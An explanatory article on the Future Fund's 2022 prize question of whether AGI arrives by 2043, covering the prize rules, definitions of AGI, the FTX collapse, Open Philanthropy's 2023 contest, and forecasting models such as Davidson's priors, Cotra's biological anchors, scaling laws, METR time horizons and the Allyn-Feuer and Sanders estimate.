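# Will AGI be developed by 2043? The question set by the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize

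## The 2022 prize and what it counted as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do the whole range of work people do, though writers disagree about how much of that work it must cover and how cheaply. Forecasts of its arrival therefore depend on the forecaster's definition as well as their view of technical progress. The question of whether anyone will develop AGI by January 1, 2043 became well known through a prize from the Future Fund, a charitable fund built on a cryptocurrency fortune. On September 23, 2022, the fund put the chance at 20% and offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that would change that estimate by enough.

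When it launched seven months earlier, in February, the Future Fund (2022) planned to give away at least $100 million within the year, and as much as $1 billion if it found enough good projects, to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It belonged to the FTX Foundation, whose main donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Nick Beckstead ran the Fund, and its small team included William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that the Fund had awarded $160 million by September 1.

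AI was one of the Fund's top priorities, but its staff thought outsiders had not examined the judgment calls behind that priority hard enough. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) listed three ways they might be wrong. The concern with AI might be "a misguided sideshow", it might deserve even more money than they were giving it, or it might be sound but aimed at the wrong parts of the problem. They strongly suspected that at least one of these was true, and expected the answer to redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. They also wanted to test prizes as a way of giving money away at scale. And they had often heard that experts could easily explain what was wrong with this sort of speculation but didn't think it worth their time, so they offered a large prize to give those experts a reason to engage.

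### The offer and its judges

The Fund published three probabilities: 20% for AGI by 2043, 60% for AGI by 2100, and 15% for a catastrophe in which humanity loses control of AGI and goes extinct or forfeits most of its potential, supposing that AGI arrives by 2070. On the 2043 question it offered these sums:

| New probability of AGI by 2043 | Prize | Change in the odds from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | $1.5 million | divided by about 8 |
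| 10% | $500,000 | divided by 2.25 |
| 45% | $500,000 | multiplied by about 3.3 |
| Above 75% | $1.5 million | multiplied by 12 |

The last column converts the thresholds into odds, which better measure how strong an argument has to be. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, 10% is 1 to 9, and 75% is 3 to 1. By this measure, the Fund required a rather stronger argument that AGI would come early than that it would come late.

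The Fund also offered smaller prizes. An analysis good enough to become the standard reference on one of the questions would win $200,000, as would the standard critique of the Fund's position, even if neither moved one of its estimates past a threshold. The three most informative entries would win $50,000 each, and at least three more would win $15,000 each, though the Fund might give fewer of these prizes if someone claimed a large one.

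Some readers objected to the thresholds. Nuño Sempere commented under the announcement that two entries might together move the Fund past a threshold that neither would reach alone, and proposed paying for every shift in proportion to its size. The rules did allow partial credit in such a case, at the Fund's discretion. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that small shifts are worth much less than their size suggests. A funder who thinks early and late AGI equally likely might split its budget evenly between preparing for each. An argument that moves it to 51% would then move 1% of the budget, and each dollar moved would do only about 1% more good than before. A shift ten times as large would move ten times as much money, with ten times the gain per dollar, so it would be worth about a hundred times as much. The calculation assumes a particular pattern of diminishing returns, but it gives a decent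 reason for paying only for large changes. Michael Dickens's objection is harder to answer. Every large prize depended on a probability, so an entrant could not win one by showing that the Fund was worried about the wrong parts of the AI problem, even though this was one of the three errors it most wanted to hear about. Beckstead answered that the Fund had started with something it could judge cleanly.

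The 20% was a subjective probability, meaning the odds at which a person would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against a claim. Someone who holds 20% would pay 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AGI arrives in time, and would sell it for the same price. One commenter pointed out that nobody collects on such a bet if AGI kills everyone, and Beckstead agreed that one should imagine the bettor watching from outside the world. The estimate also accounts for everything that might slow AI down, including regulation and war. The probabilities were Beckstead's own and, according to a footnote, did not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team or the donors. He reached them by combining several rough models with his intuitions, and did not claim they came from a detailed, tested model.

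Winning depended on changing the Fund's mind in 2022, whether or not the entrant proved right about 2043. The Fund would judge the entries itself, did not plan to read all of them and allowed no appeal. An obvious worry was that people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would be slow to admit a mistake. As a check, the Fund planned a second panel made up of superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, chosen by the company Good Judgment Inc. They would independently read a sample of the most highly rated entries and look for anyone the Fund had wrongly passed over. If they thought an entrant deserved one of the $500,000 to $1.5 million prizes and the Fund disagreed, the Fund would instead pay that entrant $200,000 or more, with at most one such award per question. In its announcement, the Fund conceded that superforecasters had shown their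 skill only on shorter-term events, and described them as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people".

### Two definitions of AGI

The Fund's definition starts from an imagined world in which cheap AI can fully replace human labor. In that world, for any job a person can do, some computer program "can do the same job for $25/hr or less". Different programs can do different jobs, so a large collection of specialized programs would qualify, as would a single general system. The imagined world also includes companies run and staffed entirely by AI.

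The Fund would count AGI as developed if AI systems powered a transformation, economic or otherwise, as profound as the one that imagined world would go through. AI could meet this standard without being able to do every job; the announcement mentions providing emotional support as work that machines might not manage. Beckstead and his colleagues thought that PASTA, the writer Holden Karnofsky's name for AI that automates scientific and technological advance, would probably count too, though they called this an empirical question. The Fund guessed that $25-an-hour labor would bring a "pretty large" transformation, but told entrants to assume whatever seemed right to them.

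The definition also automatically counts AI that causes human extinction or drastically limits humanity's future potential, because extinction would not show up as a rise in economic output. Finn Hambly asked whether this included a person using AI to design a lethal virus, and Beckstead said it did not. He would probably count an AI that formed the intention itself and then made and released the virus without human direction, even if it could not yet produce as much as a fully automated economy.

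The 2023 wording came from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), another grantmaker concerned with AI risk, which took up the question after FTX failed. Open Philanthropy (2023) defined AGI as something that people could train, quickly and affordably, to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". This differs from the Fund's definition in several ways. It requires nearly all valuable tasks, whereas the Fund's covers every job. Its cost limit also depends on what humans are paid, so a machine surgeon at $100 an hour would meet it by being cheaper than a human surgeon, but would exceed the Fund's $25 limit. The 2023 definition doesn't mention extinction, although Open Philanthropy said in a footnote that its real concern was the threat from advanced AI, and it welcomed essays about related concepts such as PASTA.

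The least settled point is whether the AI has to be deployed. On its face, the 2023 wording ("can be trained") would be satisfied before anyone put the AI to work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, whose entry put the chance below 1%, nevertheless read it as requiring AI already deployed at scale. The Fund's text gives some support to both readings. Suppose a company finishes a system in December 2042 that can do any job for $10 an hour, but has not yet rented it to anyone. The system meets the $25 test, but it has not transformed anything. Whether it counts depends on whether the $25 test is enough by itself or only sets the size of the transformation that has to follow.

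An AI that does all desk work for a dollar an hour, but no physical work, fails the $25 test because it cannot do the jobs of plumbers or nurses. It could well meet the transformation standard, because a machine that does all the desk work of science comes close to PASTA, unless laboratory work turns out to slow everything else down. Under the 2023 wording, the answer depends on how much of the world's valuable work is physical and how much a forecaster is willing to leave out of "nearly all". The Fund never said how physical labor fitted into its hourly rate. One commenter, Noah Scales, asked whether the $25 referred mainly to physical labor, perhaps by humanoid robots, and got no reply. If the price has to include the robot as well as the program, the forecast is partly about how fast factories can build robots.

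An AI that could do everything, including physical work, but cost $500 an hour would be 20 times too expensive to meet the Fund's price of $25. It would also fall far short of "nearly all" tasks under the 2023 wording, because it would replace only the few people who cost about that much. The Fund would still have to count it if it transformed the world, which could happen if a modest number of these machines, working as scientists, made discoveries worth far more than they cost. Otherwise, whether it counted would depend on how fast its price fell. A 20-fold drop takes a little over four halvings. If the system appeared at the start of 2035, its price would have to halve about every 22 months to reach $25 by January 1, 2043. If it appeared at the start of 2041, the price would have to halve about every five and a half months. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the year in which machines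 first match people at everything and still give quite different answers to the Fund's question.

### The collapse of FTX and the 2023 contest

The contest was due to stay open until December 23, 2022, but ended early. In early November, FTX customers tried to withdraw $6 billion over three days, and the exchange could not pay. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues resigned from the Fund on November 10, writing that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the integrity of the business that funded the grants. The next day, FTX filed for bankruptcy and Bankman-Fried resigned as chief executive (Morris, 2022, *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*). Beckstead added a personal note to the top of the contest announcement, saying it now seemed very unlikely that the prizes would be paid.

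By then people had spent weeks on entries, and their views differed widely. LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page, which collects posts tagged for the contest, lists both "Why I think strong general AI is coming soon" and "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely". Later in November, Open Philanthropy (2022) promised its own contest so that this work would not be wasted. It stressed that this would be a new contest with different judges and less money, but it accepted work first published on or after the day of the Fund's announcement. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) opened the contest on March 10 in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, with a deadline of May 31.

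Open Philanthropy's contest asked two questions, the chance of AGI by January 1, 2043 and the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI developed by 2070. It offered two prizes of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000. The total, $225,000, was 15% of what the Fund had offered for a single sufficiently persuasive essay. The rules were also less demanding. An essay could win without moving any judge's central estimate, by changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution or clarifying what further research would help. Changes to the judges' beliefs counted for 67% of the judging and clarifying concepts for 33%. The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, kept anonymous so that nobody could write to please a particular judge.

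The Future Fund's staff started with probabilities for AGI by 2043 that ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the same two figures at which the Fund would have paid $500,000. Even with access to the same published research, they already disagreed by as much as the Fund thought would significantly change its plans.

Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions and chose six winners. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) named them that September. Only one winning essay, by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, addressed when AGI would arrive. It argued from interest rates that markets did not expect AGI soon. The other five were about the risk from AI. Sanders, whose entry on the date did not win, commented under the announcement that he had expected three winners on each question, but conceded on rereading that the rules had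 never guaranteed this. Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

The judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays, and in some cases they rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. The announcement did not include an updated range of probabilities. When a reader asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's thinking, Schukraft said that staff opinions varied and that he would not see the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton", even among staff who had served as judges.

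## How the Future Fund arrived at 20 percent

Beckstead gave his reasons for the 20% in the prize announcement he wrote with colleagues. He thought computers would eventually be able to do whatever brains can do. He expected hardware, algorithms and the other inputs to AI to keep improving for some decades, and was less sure about the decades after that. He had very little idea how much computation AGI would need, and considered each order of magnitude (factor of ten) about equally likely, from the amount the brain uses to a few orders of magnitude less than evolution used. Progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had impressed him enough that he couldn't rule out AGI within five or ten years, but no argument he had seen for such an early date had changed his view much.

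These beliefs nearly determine the shape of the forecast. If the inputs multiply by the same factor every year, they grow by the same number of orders of magnitude every year. If the amount needed is equally likely to lie anywhere on that logarithmic scale, developers are equally likely to reach it in any given year. Once growth slows, the yearly chance falls. Beckstead described his forecast as a rough trapezoid, with about twice as much probability per year at the start as at the end of the century, and a long tail beyond 2100 to allow for stagnation and for difficulties he hadn't thought of. He endorsed the shape more strongly than this justification for it.

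The 20% follows from assuming that the probability per year starts at *h* in September 2022 and falls in a straight line to *h*/2 at the start of 2100, 77.3 years later. The area under the line, 77.3 × 0.75*h*, has to equal 60%, his probability of AGI by 2100, so *h* is about 1.03% a year. By January 1, 2043, the yearly probability has fallen to about 0.90%, so the average up to then is about 0.97%, which over 20.3 years comes to just under 20%.

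The 20% estimate for 2043 therefore adds little to the 60% estimate for 2100. With this shape, about a third of the probability before 2100 falls before 2043, so even someone certain of AGI by 2100 would give only a 33% chance of AGI by 2043. An entrant who wanted to raise the Fund's estimate to its 45% threshold had to dispute the shape, for instance by arguing that AGI needed an amount of computation that developers would soon have. With the same shape, if Beckstead had learned nothing since 2022 except that AGI had not arrived, his 20% would have fallen only to about 16% by December 2026.

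### Davidson's estimate from past failure

One of the models Beckstead blended uses almost no information about how AI works. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year a meeting at Dartmouth founded the field. Each year this person hears how much effort people have put into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked when this person should expect AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost, so physical jobs don't count.

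The traditional tool for this kind of problem is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). With 64 failed years by 2020, the chance of AGI is 1/66 in the next year and about 20% by 2036. But the rule implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

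Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability of his own choosing, 1/*N*. After *n* failures, the chance for the next year is

1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

where *v*, the "number of virtual successes", controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate. With his preferred values, *N* = 300 and *v* = 1, the chance starts at 1/300 and falls to 1/364 after 64 failures. The chance that all of the next 16 years fail as well is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Everything cancels except 363/379, or about 96%, which leaves 4% for AGI by 2036. The 64 years of failure lowered the yearly chance by less than a fifth, because someone who expects a project to take centuries learns little from its first few decades.

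The result depends almost entirely on the choice of 300. Davidson based it on comparisons with other ambitious research efforts and with earlier technologies that transformed work. He called these arguments fairly weak, and his preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100 gives 1% to 9% by 2036. He also tried other definitions of a trial, such as a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers or in the computation behind the largest AI system. Both were growing fast, so the coming years would contain many more trials, and his central estimates rose to 8% and 15%. Combining the three versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, he arrived at 8% by 2036. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives Davidson's figure for 2060 as about 13%. A straight line between the two figures gives 9% or 10% by 2043, about half of Beckstead's estimate.

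The method doesn't account for how close AI already is to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 it is a reason to think the figures are too low.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the date from the technology itself. In 2020 she released her *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that its numbers were still very much in flux. She asked when a developer could afford the computation to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She measured computation in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations.

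Nobody knew how many FLOP this would take. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation it took to produce one. The question has several reasonable readings, which she called biological anchors. The research group Epoch AI summarized her median estimates, all of which assume the algorithms of 2020:

| Anchor | What it measures | FLOP | Weight |
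|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a brain-sized network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
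| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six were far too low. For comparison, GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

Cotra gave most of the weight to the three horizon anchors. She assumed a network that does as much computation per second of experience as a brain. From existing networks, she estimated how many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) such a network would have and how many examples it would take to train them. The horizon is the amount of experience that makes up one example. A system learning to predict the next word can be scored immediately, but one learning to manage a company might have to run for months before it's clear whether a decision was good, in which case each example would take vastly more computation.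 Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

She then estimated when developers could afford these amounts. She expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the required amount every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP.

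For the medium-horizon anchor, she assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the requirement every two years, up to a thousandfold reduction. The hardware figure for 2025 is the one she adopted in 2022, which Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

| | 2025 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | $181 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
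| FLOP that the money buys | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 4.4 × 10³¹ |
| FLOP required | 5.3 × 10³³ | 2.9 × 10³¹ |

In 2025 the developer falls short by a factor of about 1.4 million. The three trends together shrink the gap by a factor of 2.6 a year, so the run becomes affordable during 2039. At that rate, a tenfold error in any of the inputs moves the date by only about two and a half years. The anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, which makes a difference of three decades or more in the date.

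Cotra's model, averaged over all the anchors, gave about an 8% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her own median for transformative AI was 2050. A straight line between the model's figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about a third by 2043, so Beckstead's 20% lies between Davidson's answer and that figure.

By the time of the prize, though, Cotra expected transformative AI sooner. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published on August 2, 2022, seven weeks before the announcement, gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. That is more than 50% by 2043, above the Fund's 45% threshold. Beckstead acknowledged the change but kept his own estimate. Part of the change came from hardware. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used for reference, large companies paid two to three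 times less than she had assumed, and developers were getting more out of each chip. By the arithmetic above, those corrections bring the forecast forward by only two or three years. A later comment of hers implied even odds by 2031 or 2032, but for a substantially weaker milestone.

In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) reran Cotra's model with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Hadshar kept Cotra's estimates of the required computation but replaced her trends with the median forecasts of 31 or 32 superforecasters. The chance of affording the computation by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median date moved to around 2090, or 2080 according to Hadshar. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but expected the price of computation to halve only every 4.1 years and spending to double only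 every 8.4 years. Spending made the most difference, and the superforecasters underestimated it. They expected the largest experiment by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimates already exceeded that by 2023. The rerun is therefore good evidence that the date depends heavily on spending, but only weak evidence that the date is late.

### Does the brain tell us what AI needs?

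The main objection to Cotra's method is that a machine may work so differently from a brain that the amount of computation a brain uses is almost no guide to how much the machine needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors for roughly this reason. He also expected researchers to find new methods whose benefits could not be expressed as steady improvement in algorithms. People learned to build airplanes between 1900 and 1920, but a chart of engine efficiency would not have predicted the date.

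In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He argued that training one enormous network is a brute-force way to build AI. If researchers find a better way, AI arrives sooner, so the date when brute force becomes affordable is a rough upper limit. This reply works against critics who expect better ideas, but not against those who think the methods of 2020 would fail at any affordable scale, a possibility to which Cotra gave little weight.

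Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reported that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel. It also judged that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind had yet appeared, although he was right that Cotra's date was too late.

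### What scaling laws predict

Cotra's confidence in large networks rested partly on scaling laws, measured formulas for how a model's error falls as it grows. Error here means how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that it falls along a smooth curve over many orders of magnitude, with each tenfold increase in computation cutting it by about 11%. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

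error = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 1.69 is the part of the error that scaling cannot remove, because text is never fully predictable. Kaplan's team had recommended putting most of any extra computation into larger models. Hoffmann's team found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, and tested this by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens, and took about the same amount of computation to train. The formula gives an error of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher.

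That difference is under 3%, yet on a broad multiple-choice exam Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60%. The formula predicts the errors but not the exam scores, or the error at which a model could do an accountant's job. The error is an average over every word in a large body of text, while a job may depend on getting a few rare decisions right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts scaling laws among the forecasting inputs with real predictive value, which is fair for forecasts of error.

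Hoffmann's result also weakened the case for using the brain as an anchor. A reader of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed out that an animal can get more data only by living longer or taking in information faster, both of which have large disadvantages. Brains may therefore have evolved to be larger than they would have with unlimited data, and a much smaller network trained on plenty of text might match a person. Another reader disputed the argument.

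### Growth faster than Cotra assumed

Cotra's largest mistake was about how quickly algorithms improve. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of 2 to 3.5 years for transformative AI, reasoning that progress would be faster on a narrow, well-defined test. Later research suggested that progress is instead faster at the frontier than on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

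Astral Codex Ten compared the forecasts with measurements that John Crox had assembled in 2025, mostly from Epoch AI. Cotra, and Davidson in a later model, had expected effective computation (raw computation multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Raw computation grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, while the forecasters had expected an improvement of about 30%. Davidson's model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. With the measured growth rates, Crox got 2030.

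The worked example moves by a similar amount. Under Cotra's long-run trends, the 1.4-million-fold gap took nearly 15 years to close. With 10.7-fold growth a year, it closes in six, so the run becomes affordable around 2031. This estimate ignores her thousandfold limit on algorithmic progress, which developers would exceed before then. It also assumes that raw computation keeps growing at its recent pace, even though spending can't outgrow the economy for long.

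### METR's time horizon

Even a perfect forecast of computation wouldn't establish what the resulting AI can do. By 2025 many forecasters had turned to a measure based on tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI systems on the same ones. It then fits a curve to show how an AI's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The AI's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An AI with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the AI itself takes.

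The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used time horizons much as Cotra had used the brain. Its original model used them to estimate how much effective computation a fully automated programmer would require, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group has since given more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On November 20, 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Earlier that year, Cotra, who had joined METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software forecasts from January felt "much too conservative".

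Small differences in the doubling time change the forecasts a lot. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated a doubling time of 170 days (about 5.6 months) and projected that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same growth would take about two years and seven months.

The time horizon also depends on the kind of task and the reliability required. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For the same tasks at 90% reliability, it predicted a horizon closer to hours or days. An employer who can easily check the work and try again may accept 50% reliability, but few hospitals would. METR's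 tasks also don't include nursing or plumbing, and the time horizon doesn't measure whether the AI costs less than $25 an hour.

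## The 2023 argument that the chance is below 1 percent

Physical work and cost are central to the best-known argument that AGI will almost certainly not arrive by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the chance at 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, had a doctorate in applied physics and had won prizes in several forecasting tournaments. They expected stunning progress in AI within 20 years and gave a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100.

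They used "transformative AGI" to mean the contest's AGI, which they read as already deployed at scale. They set the price at $25 an hour, including a share of the training cost and a robot body where the job needs one. They then listed ten things that all have to happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that all ten happen.

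| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in bulk | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not delay it past the deadline | 70% | 0.74% |
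| AI itself does not cause such a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression does not | 95% | 0.40% |

The five technical steps alone bring the chance down to about 1.1%. The cost step has the lowest estimate, but treating it as certain would raise the overall chance only to about 2.5%. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" invites readers to try their own numbers and predicts that they will struggle to get above 10%. Treating the algorithms, fast learning and low cost all as certain gives just over 10%. The estimated chance of avoiding all five possible delays is 38%, so a reader who accepts that figure can't reach the Future Fund's 45% threshold even if every technical problem is certain to be solved.

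A looser definition of AGI raises the estimate less than one might expect. Someone who thinks AGI needs neither robots nor mass deployment can remove the robot and production steps, which raises the total to 1.4%. One commenter argued that an expensive superhuman AGI should also count, because the contest was concerned with existential risk. Removing the cost step as well raises the total to 9%.

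### Why the technical steps looked hard

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assessed the algorithms by looking at tasks that had resisted years of effort. Researchers had mapped all 302 neurons of a tiny worm but couldn't get a simulated worm to crawl or eat. Car companies had repeatedly promised self-driving within a few years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years or perhaps ten. Six years later there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that AI lacked something fundamental that nobody could identify exactly.

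They doubted that AI would learn quickly enough because practice can take a long time. An AI can play millions of games of Go in a few hours because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and determine who won. But an AI chef adjusting a soufflé recipe after each attempt would have to wait for the oven, just as a human would. In a later comment, Sanders explained that the slow part is deploying a system, collecting data, retraining it and redeploying it. If AGI appeared in 2038 and then needed 20 years of experience to become a good lawyer, it would miss the 2043 deadline.

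The robot step requires robots to be cheap enough and numerous enough. If a robot lasts 20,000 hours and can account for $10 of the $25 hourly cost, it can cost up to $200,000. The authors guessed that Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas cost roughly that much, and Tesla was talking about $20,000 for its own robot. They were more worried about quantity. They estimated that factories would have to make about 40 million robots a year for AI to do a tenth of the world's work.

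For chips and power, they considered seven levels of need, from under 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips) to over a billion, and treated each as equally likely. They put the chance of meeting the need at 98% for each of the two lowest levels and at 3% or less for each of the three highest. The average across all seven levels is 46%.

This step seems to take too little account of the step on cost. If running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour, it probably needs relatively little computation. In the paper's low case for running AGIs, doing a tenth of the world's work takes 300,000 wafers and 30 large power plants. In its tables, the chance of making that many wafers is 90% to 99%, and the chance of building that many plants is 67% to 95%. Training could still require far more of both, which is the better reason for an estimate as low as 46%.

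### Where the 16 percent comes from

Cotra had estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, one each time one of its connections fires, and used 10¹⁶ in several calculations to be safe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied these figures by about 100,000, to get 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second. A factor of 1,000 came from an experiment in which Beniaguev and colleagues needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate a single real one. The other factor of 100 came from the fact that a neuron fires about once a second but could fire 100 times. They argued that it computes at each of those opportunities, whether or not it fires.

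In 2023, renting an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip, cost $2.50 an hour by the authors' optimistic estimate. They assumed it delivered 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second. Matching the brain would take 100,000 to a million of these chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. That cost has to fall by about five orders of magnitude to get below $25 an hour and leave room for the cost of training and robots.

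Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected better hardware to increase computation per dollar by at most about a hundredfold. It had been growing about 27% a year, which would multiply it by roughly 38 over 15 years. They left the remaining five years for building the factories. They thought even this pace might not last, since chipmakers expected slower progress, and they gave less than a 1% chance to a replacement for the transistor arriving in time. Electricity was another obstacle. At 2023 efficiency, power alone would cost about $100,000 an hour for an AGI that needed the most computation in their estimated range.

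The rest of the saving therefore had to come from AGI needing much less computation than the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they had little idea how much it would need, so they set out ten levels, each ten times the one before, and gave each level a 10% chance. The table combines those levels with their hardware forecast.

| FLOP per second an AGI needs | Chance | Hardware gain that brings the cost below $25 | Chance of that gain | Contribution |
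|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or less | 10% | 10-fold | 98% | 9.8% |
| 10¹⁷ | 10% | 100-fold | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10¹⁸ | 10% | 1,000-fold | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10¹⁹ | 10% | 10,000-fold | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10²⁰ or more | 60% | beyond their range | 0% | 0% |

These contributions add up to 15.6%. The total is sensitive to rounding because several combinations come out at exactly $25. Counting those as successes gives a probability of about 26% for the step and 0.64% for the whole chain.

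Nearly two-thirds of the 16% comes from the top row, where an AGI needs at most 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which was Cotra's cautious estimate for the brain. Someone who accepts her estimate and expects an AGI to need about as much computing power as a brain would put this step at 98% without disputing anything about chips. Most of the disagreement is about how much useful work a neuron does. Sanders accepted that his brain estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too high, and said that lowering it would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the step's probability.

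### Christiano's objections

In a long reply to the essay, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked what the 60% for algorithms could mean. Developers can often make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. He guessed that the methods of 2013, with enough computation and some adjustment, could do more or less anything AI did in 2023. If so, there is no separate moment at which someone invents "the algorithms", and the chance of having good enough ones depends on what they cost to run.

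Sanders answered that the 60% referred to algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. This definition makes the step meaningful, but the step then overlaps with those on learning and cost. The two sides also disagreed about what the methods of 2023 could do. Another commenter imagined using them to train a model with 10⁵⁰ FLOP, a physically impossible amount, on all the data people have ever produced and every computer game. He gave this an 80% chance of reaching AGI. Sanders put the chance of success on a first attempt at 0.0%, to the nearest tenth of a percent.

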